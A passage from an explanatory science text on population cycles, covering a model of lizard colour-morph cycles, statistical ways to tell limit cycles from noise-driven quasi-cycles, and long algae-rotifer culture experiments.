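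Some versions of the new model do cycle, including one with a period of six generations, close to the five years observed in nature. The model with three inherited types has a period of 44 generations. Corl and colleagues note that climate and competition among females may also contribute.

They also simulated the effect of population size. With 100 lizards, the model with three inherited types lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. When the model had two variants and 40% of males carrying the blue one became yellow, 3% of runs lost a variant. When the proportion of yellow males adjusted to the number of orange males in each generation, no run did. A strategy that develops in response to conditions can return after it disappears, so a small population is much less likely to lose it permanently.

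### How to tell a noisy limit cycle from a quasi-cycle

Limit cycles and quasi-cycles can both produce a clear peak in the power spectrum. In 2007, Pineda-Krch and colleagues showed that two other properties of a predator-prey record can help distinguish them.

One is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the record matches a copy of itself shifted in time. In a quasi-cycle, the autocorrelation fades as fast as the population returns to its steady state. In McKane and Newman's predator-prey example, it falls to about a third after one period and 4% after three. In a limit cycle, it fades only as the timing drifts.

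The other property is the distribution of population sizes. In a quasi-cycle, sizes near the average are the most common. A population on a limit cycle passes quickly through the average and spends more time near its highest and lowest sizes, so the distribution tends to have two peaks. For example, a sine wave is in the middle half of its range 33% of the time, while a normal distribution with the same standard deviation has 52% of its values in that interval.

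It takes roughly 30 independent observations to tell 33% from 52%. In McKane and Newman's example, one cycle provides only about two, no matter how often the animals are counted, because counts taken close together are similar. Telling the two percentages apart from the distribution alone would therefore take about 15 cycles, or about 150 if the oscillations faded ten times more slowly.

Pineda-Krch and colleagues found that the two properties together can be used to classify even fairly short and imperfect records. Weakly damped quasi-cycles are still the hardest to classify, because their autocorrelation also lasts for many periods.

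The reasoning assumes constant conditions, but a regular outside influence, such as the seasons, can also produce lasting autocorrelation and two peaks. The main lizard record covers only about five cycles under changing weather, so this test could not determine which kind of cycle the record contains.

### Algae and rotifers

Laboratory cultures can provide longer records under constant conditions. In 2020, Blasius and colleagues reported on cultures of algae and rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals that fed on the algae. The longest oscillations lasted about 50 cycles, or around 300 rotifer generations. For most of that time, rotifer numbers followed algae numbers with a nearly constant delay. This pattern sometimes disappeared for a while and then returned, which Blasius and colleagues attribute to random disturbances.

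Predators lag behind their prey in both limit cycles and quasi-cycles, so a constant delay does not prove a limit cycle. The size of the swings is more informative. If demographic noise were as strong as in McKane and Newman's example, a population averaging 10,000 predators would have a standard deviation of only about 170, or 1.7%. Much larger swings in a culture of that size would be evidence of a limit cycle, unless synchronised births or changing conditions were amplifying the oscillation.

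A more direct test would vary N by growing the same species at the same densities in vessels of different sizes. If the swings come from a quasi-cycle, their relative amplitude should halve in a vessel four times as large.
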